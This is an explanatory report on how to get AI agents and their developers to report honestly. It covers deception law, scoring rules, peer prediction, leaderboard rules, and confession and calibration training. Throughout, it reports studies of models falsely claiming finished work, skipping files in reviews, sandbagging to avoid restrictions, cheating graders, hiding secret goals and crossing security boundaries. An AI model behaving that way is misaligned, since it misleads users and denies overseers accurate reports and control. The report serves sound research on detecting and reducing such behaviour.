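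Greenblatt doesn't accuse Anthropic of lying, and he says it is unclear how misleading its descriptions are. He also mentions that Anthropic's system cards are the main source of evidence for a fault he has seen less often himself, in which agents use passwords they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to finish a task. Anthropic would be unlikely to publish this if it were trying to hide its models' faults.

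In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but he thought it very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to check. If he is right, the results in system cards may improve faster than the behaviour they are meant to describe. Anthropic could test this by running its measurements on tasks its critics choose.

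### What the law requires

Several US laws already apply to false performance claims, although none of them sets rules for benchmark scores.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general text. The resulting order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

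Securities law protects investors, including those who buy shares in private companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially false statements and statements that mislead by omitting a material fact. The person responsible must have acted knowingly or, in most courts' view, recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate this part of the rule, but a half-truth can. A company is therefore safer publishing no scores than publishing the best of ten and hiding the rest.

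The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission has brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he told investors that AI completed purchases when human workers were completing them by hand.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developers of AI models that require the most computing power from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per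 violation from these large developers. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

An inflated coding score would therefore fall under the advertising and securities rules, while a misleadingly low score on a bioweapons test could violate SB 53. Undisclosed selection is harder to classify. A developer who publishes the best of ten runs can say that the model did score 73%, and the commission could answer that a reasonable buyer takes 73% to be its normal score. To support that argument, the commission would need the other nine results, which only the developer has unless an audit law or a subpoena forces it to share them.

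## Can scoring rules make honest reporting the best strategy?

A scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy if somebody eventually learns the right answer and the reporter gains nothing from its report except the score. Few real reports meet both conditions. Theory describes fairly precisely what goes wrong when they don't, but there is much less evidence that AI models respond to incentives as the theory assumes.

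### Making wrong answers costly

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than admitting uncertainty, and a model that is only 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models state falsehoods confidently.

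Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold *t* and charges *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to earn

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points and should say that it doesn't know.

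A scoring rule for work reports can treat "the task is done" as an answer and "I couldn't confirm that it works" as "I don't know". The confidence required to report "done" can depend on how much time a false report wastes. If a true "done" saves the developer an hour and a false one wastes three, the threshold should be 0.75.

The penalty works only if the grader notices the errors. If it catches half of the wrong answers and gives the rest a point each, a wrong answer loses 1 point on average instead of 3, and the confidence needed to justify answering falls from 75% to 50%. If it catches fewer than a quarter, guessing always raises the expected score, for the same reason that overclaiming is rewarded when a grader rarely checks.

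The model's confidence also has to match its accuracy. An agent as overconfident as one of the code reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, always 77% sure but right only 22% of the time, would answer every question with the 0.75 threshold and lose an average of 2.12 points per question. The penalty would expose the agent's overconfidence but wouldn't improve its judgement during the test.

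### Scoring a stated probability

A reader who wants to know whether an agent is 76% or 99% sure needs the agent to state a probability, because a 75% threshold can't separate the two. A *proper scoring rule* scores stated probabilities so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Under a *strictly* proper rule, every other statement gives a worse expected score. Economists call a procedure *incentive-compatible* when the honest report is the reporter's best choice.

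The best-known strictly proper rule comes from Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. It charges the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent believes that its work will succeed with probability *p* but states *q*, it loses (1 − *q*)² after a success and *q*² after a failure. Its expected loss is

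$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The agent can't change the second term, so it does best by setting *q* equal to *p*. Any other value of *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to its expected penalty.

Under the Brier score, an agent that believes it has a 70% chance of success expects an average penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%. The exaggeration adds 0.04, the square of the 0.2 overstatement. Reporting 75% would add only 0.0025, so a small benefit from somewhere else can make a small exaggeration worthwhile.

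### A bonus for confidence

Approval can provide that benefit. Suppose a developer lets an agent merge its own code changes whenever it states a confidence of at least *τ*, and that acting without approval is worth a bonus *B* to the agent. An agent whose true confidence *p* is below *τ* can report honestly and forgo the bonus, or state exactly *τ* and pay the cost of exaggerating. It gains by inflating its confidence when

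$$B > (\tau - p)^2$$

With *p* = 0.7 and *τ* = 0.9, any bonus above 0.04 is enough to make overstating confidence the better strategy. A bonus of 0.25 would do the same for every agent whose true confidence is between 40% and 90%.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition and proves that an agent cannot always fully achieve three aims: choosing the action with the highest reward for the task, stating its true chance of success every time, and acting without human approval. The aims conflict if approval depends on stated confidence and, on some tasks, the best action is less likely to succeed than the approval threshold requires. The model assumes that the agent knows its chance of success, that the reader doesn't, and that a strictly proper rule scores the agent's statements.

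The proof is short. If the best action has a 70% chance of success and the threshold is 90%, an honest agent reports 70% and isn't approved. It can get approval by lying or by switching to an easier action that it can honestly rate at 90%. The impossibility is not very surprising, since a threshold that never blocked anything would be useless. The more useful results concern how much agents will exaggerate and what the reader can do about it.

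One option is to let the chance of approval rise gradually with stated confidence. If the bonus *B* is small, the agent then overstates its confidence by about half of *B* times the slope of that rise. For example, if *B* is 0.04 and each extra percentage point of confidence adds two points to the chance of approval, the agent overstates by about four points.

A developer can also keep a sharp threshold but raise it. If the developer wants to approve tasks with at least a 70% chance of success and knows that the bonus is worth 0.04, they can set the threshold at 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. Agents whose chance of success is below 70% would lose more by claiming 90% than the bonus is worth, while those between 70% and 90% claim exactly 90%. The developer approves the right tasks even though many reports are false.

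This doesn't work for large bonuses. If *B* were 0.25, the threshold would have to be 1.2, and even a threshold of 1 would let through any agent with at least a 50% chance. The bonus must also be the same for every task, and the developer has to know its size, but nobody knows how to put a number on what autonomy is worth to a language model.

Ordinary calibration checks can miss inaccurate reports on individual tasks. They test whether an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. An agent with a 95% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 65% chance on the others could state 80% for all of them and pass. It would also clear any threshold up to 80%, but its reports wouldn't help the reader tell the good work from the bad. Lovén and colleagues therefore require the stated probability to be right for each task.

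Detecting plain exaggeration also takes a lot of data. By their bound, about 150 tasks are enough to detect a 20-point exaggeration with at most a 5% risk of error in either direction, and about 2,400 are enough for a five-point exaggeration.

### Removing the conflict

The most direct solution is to take confidence reporting away from the agent that is rewarded for approval. Lovén and colleagues propose a separate critic that is trained only to give accurate estimates and gets no bonus when the work goes ahead. In their model, this restores honest reports if the critic has as much information about the work as the agent that did it. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment had no such bonus and were still badly overconfident, though nobody had trained them specifically to give accurate estimates.

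The developer could instead require the agent to pass every task below the threshold to a trusted person or a stronger model. The requirement would have to be enforced, because an agent with a large enough bonus would still gain by exaggerating.

The model scores every report, including reports on work the developer rejects. In practice, a developer who rejects a change may never learn whether it would have worked, so an honest estimate of 40% earns no credit. Running a random sample of rejected changes in a test copy of the software would fix this, at some expense.

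The experiment in the trilemma paper doesn't settle whether a language model would inflate its confidence for a bonus. The researchers sampled up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it had assigned to its own words. A program, rather than the model, then picked the answer with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for clearing a confidence threshold. On hard tasks, 65.8% of the picked answers had confidence within the ten points just above a 70% threshold, compared with 18.6% without selection. The largest bonus raised the Brier loss by 41%.

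The result is a useful warning because developers do select among a model's answers this way. But the experiment mostly confirms the arithmetic, since the program did all the selecting with access to the correct answers, and the model had no information about the bonus.

Højmark and colleagues' study of o3 is better evidence about models, because the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. The early version's honesty depended on this much less, so we can't assume that every model behaves like the agent in the theory.

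A model can overstate its confidence without understanding the bonus. Lovén and colleagues prove that one common type of reinforcement learning pushes an honest agent's average stated confidence upwards whenever there is a bonus. The proof assumes that the agent's reports vary symmetrically around their average during training. If they don't, the push can vanish or reverse.

### Reports without a known answer

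The Brier rule scores a report against an outcome, but some outcomes are never observed. If an agent says that a literature review missed nothing important, nobody may ever find out whether that is true. *Peer prediction* avoids this problem by scoring each report on how well it predicts what another reporter will say.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, give an example that can be read as a code review. Two agents separately examine a program that has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, neither finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one of them finds the fault, and each is equally likely to find it. An agent that finds nothing should therefore believe there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing too. An agent that finds the fault knows that the other didn't.

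The scorer treats each report as the matching prediction about the other agent and scores it with a relative of the Brier rule:

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports "clean" | Score if the other reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found nothing expects a score of 5/9 from reporting "clean" and 1/3 from reporting "fault". An agent that found the fault gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honest reporting is the better choice in both cases, and the scores can be assigned without knowing whether the program is sound.

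Coordination undermines peer prediction. Two honest agents earn an average of 2/3 each, but if both always report "clean", they earn 7/9 each. Either could then earn more by switching to "fault", so two unrelated agents might not stick to such an agreement, but two copies of one model could easily end up behaving alike. It is also stable for one agent to always report "fault" and the other to always report "clean", whatever they find, because neither can earn more by changing only its own reports. Peer prediction is therefore least trustworthy when copies of one model check each other, which would also be the cheapest way to use it.

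Bergemann and colleagues extend the idea to agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. They show that peer scores can make each agent report honestly and act as the designer wishes, as long as the others do the same. The result requires that the designer know what each possible kind of agent believes about the others, that no two kinds hold the same beliefs, and that rewards be unlimited and free to give. They offer it as a theoretical benchmark. Any particular assumptions about these beliefs would be hard to justify for today's language models.

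Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the scorer to know these beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. For example, if 30% of reviewers say that a benchmark's questions have leaked and the mean prediction was 20%, "leaked" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. If the other 70% say "not leaked" and the mean prediction for that answer was 80%, it scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

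The method favours answers that are more common than people expected. A reviewer who has seen signs of a leak has reason to think others have seen them too, so she will predict more "leaked" answers than the rest of the group does. She should therefore expect her honest answer to be surprisingly common. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, and here too honesty is the best strategy only if the other respondents are honest.

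### Measuring shared information

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) adapted peer prediction to longer texts. Its LLM judge decides whether two responses, such as summaries, came from the same source, instead of which one is better, as an ordinary LLM judge does. The score is the share of same-source pairs the judge recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus one, so guessing scores about zero. If the judge recognises 80% and rejects 70%, the score is 0.5.

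This score estimates the *mutual information* between the two texts, meaning how much one reveals about the other. An agent can't increase the true value by distorting what it saw, because processing information can lose some of it but can't add more. Vague or invented summaries should therefore score lower than faithful ones.

The researchers altered texts to fool an evaluator and compared the two kinds of judging. They measured the area under the curve, roughly the chance that a method ranks a faithful case above a problematic one, where 0.5 is chance level. Their score achieved 0.70 to 0.77, against 0.54 to 0.67 for judges that rated quality. The improvement is worthwhile, but their score still ranked roughly a quarter of these pairs wrongly. Quality judges became competitive when they had reference answers and combined many comparisons.

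The method has a serious gap in handling overstatement. In theory, an agent that adds ten points to every score it reports has the same mutual information as an honest agent, because a reader who knew of the habit could subtract the ten points. Agents could also raise the scores the method gives them by agreeing to mention something that identifies the source but is otherwise useless, such as its word count. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the link between information and quality can fail when agents add shared but unhelpful content.

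Their comparison tested whether the score detects altered texts, not whether agents become more honest to earn a better score. A 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, which Bergemann and colleagues describe, is more relevant. Qiu's team used peer scores to choose which answers training should reinforce, and recovered most of the accuracy that earlier training in deception had removed. This suggests that peer scores can change a model's behaviour through training, whether or not the model understands how the scoring works.

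### Making developers rank their own models

Companies are easier to predict because they clearly respond to rankings, as Meta's private testing before Llama 4 showed. Hays and colleagues designed You-Rank-We-Rank, a rule for public rankings such as Chatbot Arena that removes most of the benefit of entering several copies of a model.

Each developer submits a ranking of its own models. The leaderboard's operators collect votes as usual, then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model its developer ranked above it. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B that Singh and colleagues entered scored 1052 and 1069. The developer could ordinarily point to the 1069, but under this rule it would keep that score only if it had ranked the luckier copy first. Otherwise both copies would get 1052. The developer can't tell in advance which copy will be lucky, so the copy it ranks first will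 score the same on average as a single entry would. The operators don't have to work out which models are copies.

Hays and colleagues simulated votes using the Arena's published scores from January 2026. Under the ordinary rule, one extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. Under the new rule, the average gain was about zero. A few models still rose by about two places because adding a competitor slightly changes every model's score. The formal guarantee is approximate and requires many models and votes.

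A developer may still have a reason to rank its models falsely. Suppose a company has a closed model with a true score of 1200 and an open-weight model with a true score of 1190. It can't win the overall table but has a good chance of winning the table for open-weight models. The closed model gets unlucky votes and scores 1180, while the open one scores 1195. A truthful ranking would lower the open model's score to 1180 because of a model that isn't in the open-weight table. If the company ranks the open model first, that model keeps its 1195.

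Applying the correction separately within each table solves this. A developer that enters each model once then does best by ranking its models truthfully, however few votes there are. But two models might appear in a different order in different tables, which could confuse readers. Another version ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to separate two models clearly, so a false or mistaken ranking can't do lasting damage.

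In the simulations, the rule usually made the overall ranking more accurate even when developers ranked their models with some errors. The benefit disappeared only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models.

The rule is more vulnerable on a live ranking, where models arrive one at a time. A developer could enter a copy of its model, see how it scores, enter another copy ranked above the first, and repeat this until one scores well by chance. Preventing this would require limiting new entries or changes to how a developer ranks its models, and the researchers leave that problem open.

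### When failing a test pays

A model, as well as its developer, might gain from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If a high score brings restrictions, a model with goals that those restrictions would hinder could gain by *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly.

Bergemann and colleagues show when such a test is useless. In their model, an agent can score below its ability but not above it. The developer uses the test result to limit what the agent may do. The agent has a bias, meaning it wants to go further than the developer would like.

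Suppose two agents spend a company's money. The right amount for each task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. The weaker agent can handle up to $80 and tends to overspend by $10. The stronger one can handle $100 and tends to overspend by $40. If the developer knew which agent it had, the formula would set limits of $80 for the weaker agent and $60 for the stronger.

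The stronger agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the $80 limit. If both agents are equally likely, the developer does best by setting one limit of about $71 for both, which requires no test. A single limit is also best whenever more capable agents are more biased. If more capable agents are less biased, the developer can give them higher limits, so they have an incentive to show their ability. The developer then does as well with the test as it would if it already knew the agent's ability and bias.

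Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which models deliberately underperformed after being warned that a high score would lead to restrictions or "unlearning". They also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much more accurately than chance. These studies show that some models can respond to an incentive to underperform when researchers make it obvious, but how often models do so in routine testing is much less clear.

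The assumption that an agent can't fake ability is harder to accept, since models have cheated on hacking and coding tests. If a weak, heavily biased agent can get a high score by cheating, it will get the higher limit too, and the test can fail even when more capable agents are safer. A developer who wants to tie permissions to test scores therefore has to prevent cheating as well as sandbagging.

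### Learning what the grader believes

A proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of whatever determines the score. When a fallible grader decides whether the work succeeded, the agent does best by forecasting the grader's verdict. Suppose an agent believes its program has a 5% chance of being correct and a 90% chance of being accepted by the grader. Under the Brier rule, it should state 90%. The rule is still proper, but it elicits the agent's belief about the verdict instead of its belief about whether the program is correct.

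In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for training. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally becomes an evaluation simulator.

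Even perfect feedback doesn't rule out training an agent to predict its evaluator's labels instead of reporting honestly. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and every label is right because the training programs are simple enough for her to check. An honest agent and one that predicts her labels give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only later, on programs with faults too subtle for her to find, where the honest agent reports the fault and the other says the code is fine. Training that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and doesn't favour one equally successful agent over another, may produce either one.

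The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome. Real training might favour honest agents for some other reason, perhaps because predicting the engineer takes more work than checking the code, or it might favour simulators. The proof also assumes that the agent performs optimally even when circumstances change, and that it describes the world with the same variables its developers use. Current models meet neither assumption exactly.

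The result is still relevant to them because it doesn't require an agent to want to deceive or to understand its incentives. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback based on a model's internal workings as well as its answers, which the theorem wouldn't cover. Developers can also pay experts to check some of the hardest answers and use the checked answers in training. This leaves fewer questions on which the two kinds of agent would differ, but it can't separate them on questions that even the experts would get wrong.

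## Can AI agents be trained or instructed to report honestly?

Training can make AI agents much more honest about failure, but the gains are largest in situations similar to their training. Instructions also help, though a general request for disclosure often isn't enough.

### Rewarding the admission of failure

After o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for saying so. OpenAI based these tasks on situations in which earlier models had been especially deceptive. Some coding tasks needed network access that the agent didn't have, or were far too large to finish. Other tasks depended on a web browser or another tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. In a third group, OpenAI removed something essential from the request, such as the image a question was about.

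It matters that the developer knows these tasks are impossible. If admitting failure earned 0.5 on every task and finishing earned 1, an agent with a 40% chance of finishing would earn more on average by giving up. Rewarding admissions only on impossible tasks removes most of this incentive, as long as the agent can recognise which tasks are impossible.

The table shows how often OpenAI classed the responses of o3 and the "thinking" versions of later models as deceptive.

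| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

*OpenAI ran the tests for the first two models separately from those for the last two, so comparisons are safest within each pair.*

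GPT-5 did far better than o3, but the first three tests closely resemble GPT-5's training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable and badly specified questions, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% for o3 to 53% for GPT-5. The two models also differ in many other ways, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the new training.

Later results were mixed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in fewer ordinary conversations than GPT-5.1 but more often answered questions about images it didn't have. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to prompts with rules such as "Only output an integer", which prevent the model from saying that an image is missing. Strict formats can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient.

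The rise in coding deception may be less serious than it appears. When the task didn't match the code supplied, GPT-5.2 tended to write the entire missing program. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model was trying to do the job rather than claiming success without trying.

A goal in the prompt can also make a model less honest, even after it has learned to admit that a tool is broken. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs when the prompt gave it a goal, and in 21% when the prompt pushed the goal strongly. The figures for o3 were 0% and 1%, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo's tests.

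### Impossible tasks and unfinished ones

The later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 205 of their 219 incomplete file reviews, or 93.6%. This rate is not directly comparable to GPT-5's 17% on impossible coding tasks or 2.1% in conversations, because the tests measure different things.

The 2.1% is a share of all responses, including the many in which nothing went wrong. Counted the same way, GPT-5.6's figure would be 68%, since the models did 300 reviews in total. The 17% is a closer comparison because every task in that test was impossible. But OpenAI defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions, and the 93.6% includes reports that simply didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues found explicit false claims of full coverage in 48.4% of the incomplete GPT-5.6 reviews.

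Another difference between the tasks probably matters more. A broken tool produces an error message that the agent can report, but nothing interrupts an agent that stops early in a file review it could have finished. An agent that has learned to report obstacles may still not mention the 59 files it never opened.

Good results on impossible tasks therefore don't guarantee honest reports on long, feasible ones. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after learning to exploit its graders. Standard safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

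### Confessions

OpenAI has also tried training a model to write a second report about its answer, while leaving the answer itself alone. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model received a system message requesting a "confession". It had to list every instruction and objective the answer should have met, including implicit ones, analyse whether the answer had met each, and list any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

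An LLM judge scored the confession for honesty alone, and its score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a coding test could therefore keep its reward for passing and earn a further reward by admitting it had cheated. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained the model on confessions 25% of the time, and in those cases did not train it on the task itself.

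In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the lengths right. It wrote in its confession that it had not met this requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate of misbehaviour, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved half of the time, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, but if it misbehaved a tenth of the time, it failed to confess 44% of them.

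*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training, using tests that covered scheming, hacking, broken instructions and invented facts. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, since it rarely accused itself falsely even before this training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the objective it had failed, instead of saying it was unsure whether it had done anything wrong.

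Most types of misbehaviour showed this improvement, but results for sandbagging seemed to get worse. In that test, the prompt stated that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline. A developer reading such a confession would at least learn that the score was unreliable, though not why.

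Nearly all of the other failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions should therefore work better for deliberate cheating than for honest error, since a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, such as a miscount. Similarly, an agent that has lost track of which files it read may confess nothing unless it checks its tool calls.

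Confessions also don't correct the original answer. The letter still contained false word counts, and the user would know only if the developer passed on the confession or acted on it.

Developers can also have another model monitor the agent's written reasoning for misbehaviour. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, although these tests mostly measured what had influenced an answer, not whether the model had done something wrong. The confession's fixed format may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning.

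### Could a model learn to fake a confession?

The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a model might learn to write whatever gets a high score, even if it is false. It could admit a minor fault to hide a serious one, or deny any fault in persuasive detail.

Barak and colleagues reply that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose the judge accepts an honest admission with probability *h* and a false denial with probability *d*. Admitting then has the higher expected reward whenever *h* > *d*. In their example, a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward on the task. But a model that has cheated can point to the trick in its code, which is easy to verify. Even if the judge would accept half of all false denials, confessing has the higher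 expected reward as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest admissions.

OpenAI tested this with the word-count tasks, using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it with false labels, so the judge recognised fewer failures as training went on. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence for the reply, because the model confessed honestly even though it had learned to exploit the same judge.

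However, a word count is easy to check once somebody has pointed out the problem. Suppose an agent skims a proof, and the judge can't tell from the record whether it checked every step. If the judge accepts 90% of claims of careful checking but only 80% of admissions of skimming, perhaps because the admissions contain less detail, lying earns more reward on average. The result from Friedl and colleagues on fallible evaluators applies here too, since a model that perfectly maximised the confession reward would tell the judge what the judge was inclined to believe.

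The existing results don't rule out that more training would produce better lies. OpenAI used relatively little computing power and data, and describes the work as a proof of concept. In the sandbagging confessions, the model admitted its wrong answers but not its motive. It may have admitted only what the judge could check, or it may just as easily not have been asked clearly enough about its motive.

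Developers could also make confessions unreliable by punishing them. If a developer lowers the reward for every answer that the model confesses to having faked, the model earns the most reward by faking the answer and denying it. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour selects for dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, benign ones. It is safer to use a confession to find and fix the task or grader that the model exploited.

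### Admitting small mistakes

A model can learn to admit misbehaviour without training on examples of that misbehaviour. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The model learned both to make occasional mistakes and to admit them.

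The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks in which the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) contained a secret goal and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to book visitors only on American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

When asked about a hidden goal it had been given, ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of cases where it had none. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals detected with the share of detections that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questioning drew out between 28% and 100% of the goal's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the ordinary model.

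Training on school questions carried over surprisingly far, but the result has limited relevance to work reports. The secret goal was in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. The model admitted having the goal whether or not it had achieved it, and it kept pursuing such goals about as often as before.

The training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when it conflicted with the user's instructions. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. The instruction to keep the goal secret was also in the system prompt, so the model may have made some of its admissions because it had become less obedient. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

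In follow-up experiments, a model trained only on admissions, without also being trained to produce the wrong answers, revealed none of the details of its hidden goals. Other experiments used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, mostly eliminated the effect. Training it to call them true restored much of the effect.

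A developer who grades reports only on whether they are true may therefore teach a model to make statements it has no reason to believe. For work reports, it makes more sense to reward agreement with the evidence the agent had. If a faulty tool returned a success message for an upload, training should reward a report that accurately repeats that message.

Other work provides some support for general honesty training. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods across a range of settings in which models lie. The best methods involved prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general anti-deception data.

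### Rewarding accurate confidence

An agent can't admit a mistake it hasn't noticed, but it can learn to say how likely it is to be wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, then rewarded it with

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81, so the model gains by finding better answers as well as by stating its confidence accurately.

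Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The choice of penalty also matters. With the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average. With a logarithmic penalty, it would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets, including mathematics and general knowledge.

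| | Right-or-wrong reward | Same, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 63.0% | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, training task | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.9% | 52.6% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other tasks | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

*Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 0.37 means 37 percentage points.*

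The calibration reward nearly eliminated the error on the training task with little or no loss of accuracy, while the prompt alone helped only slightly. On other tasks, the reward halved the error but still left the model off by 21 points on average. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another.

The training made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just lowering every estimate. Given one right and one wrong answer on the training task, the model rated the right one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training. By contrast, when Kaddour and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs, its estimates fell about equally for good and bad code.

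These were short questions with known answers. A developer could try the same reward on coding agents by asking them how confident they are in their code before running hidden tests. The reward would probably do less to reduce the false claims in the file reviews, because an agent can check its own record to see whether it opened a file and doesn't need to estimate.

### Grading the record

A grader that can read the record should catch more false claims than one that sees only the final message. Luo and colleagues' LLM judge, for example, caught 78% of the faulty research projects when it had the logs and code.

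Suppose a grader in training caught false claims of success at that rate, and that an accepted claim earned a reward of 1 and a caught one earned 0. A false claim would then earn 0.22 on average, slightly more than the 0.2 for an admission in the earlier example, so the developer would also have to raise the reward for admissions or penalise caught claims. The judge also flagged 30% of the sound projects, and a grader that did the same would reduce the average reward for a true claim of success to 0.70.

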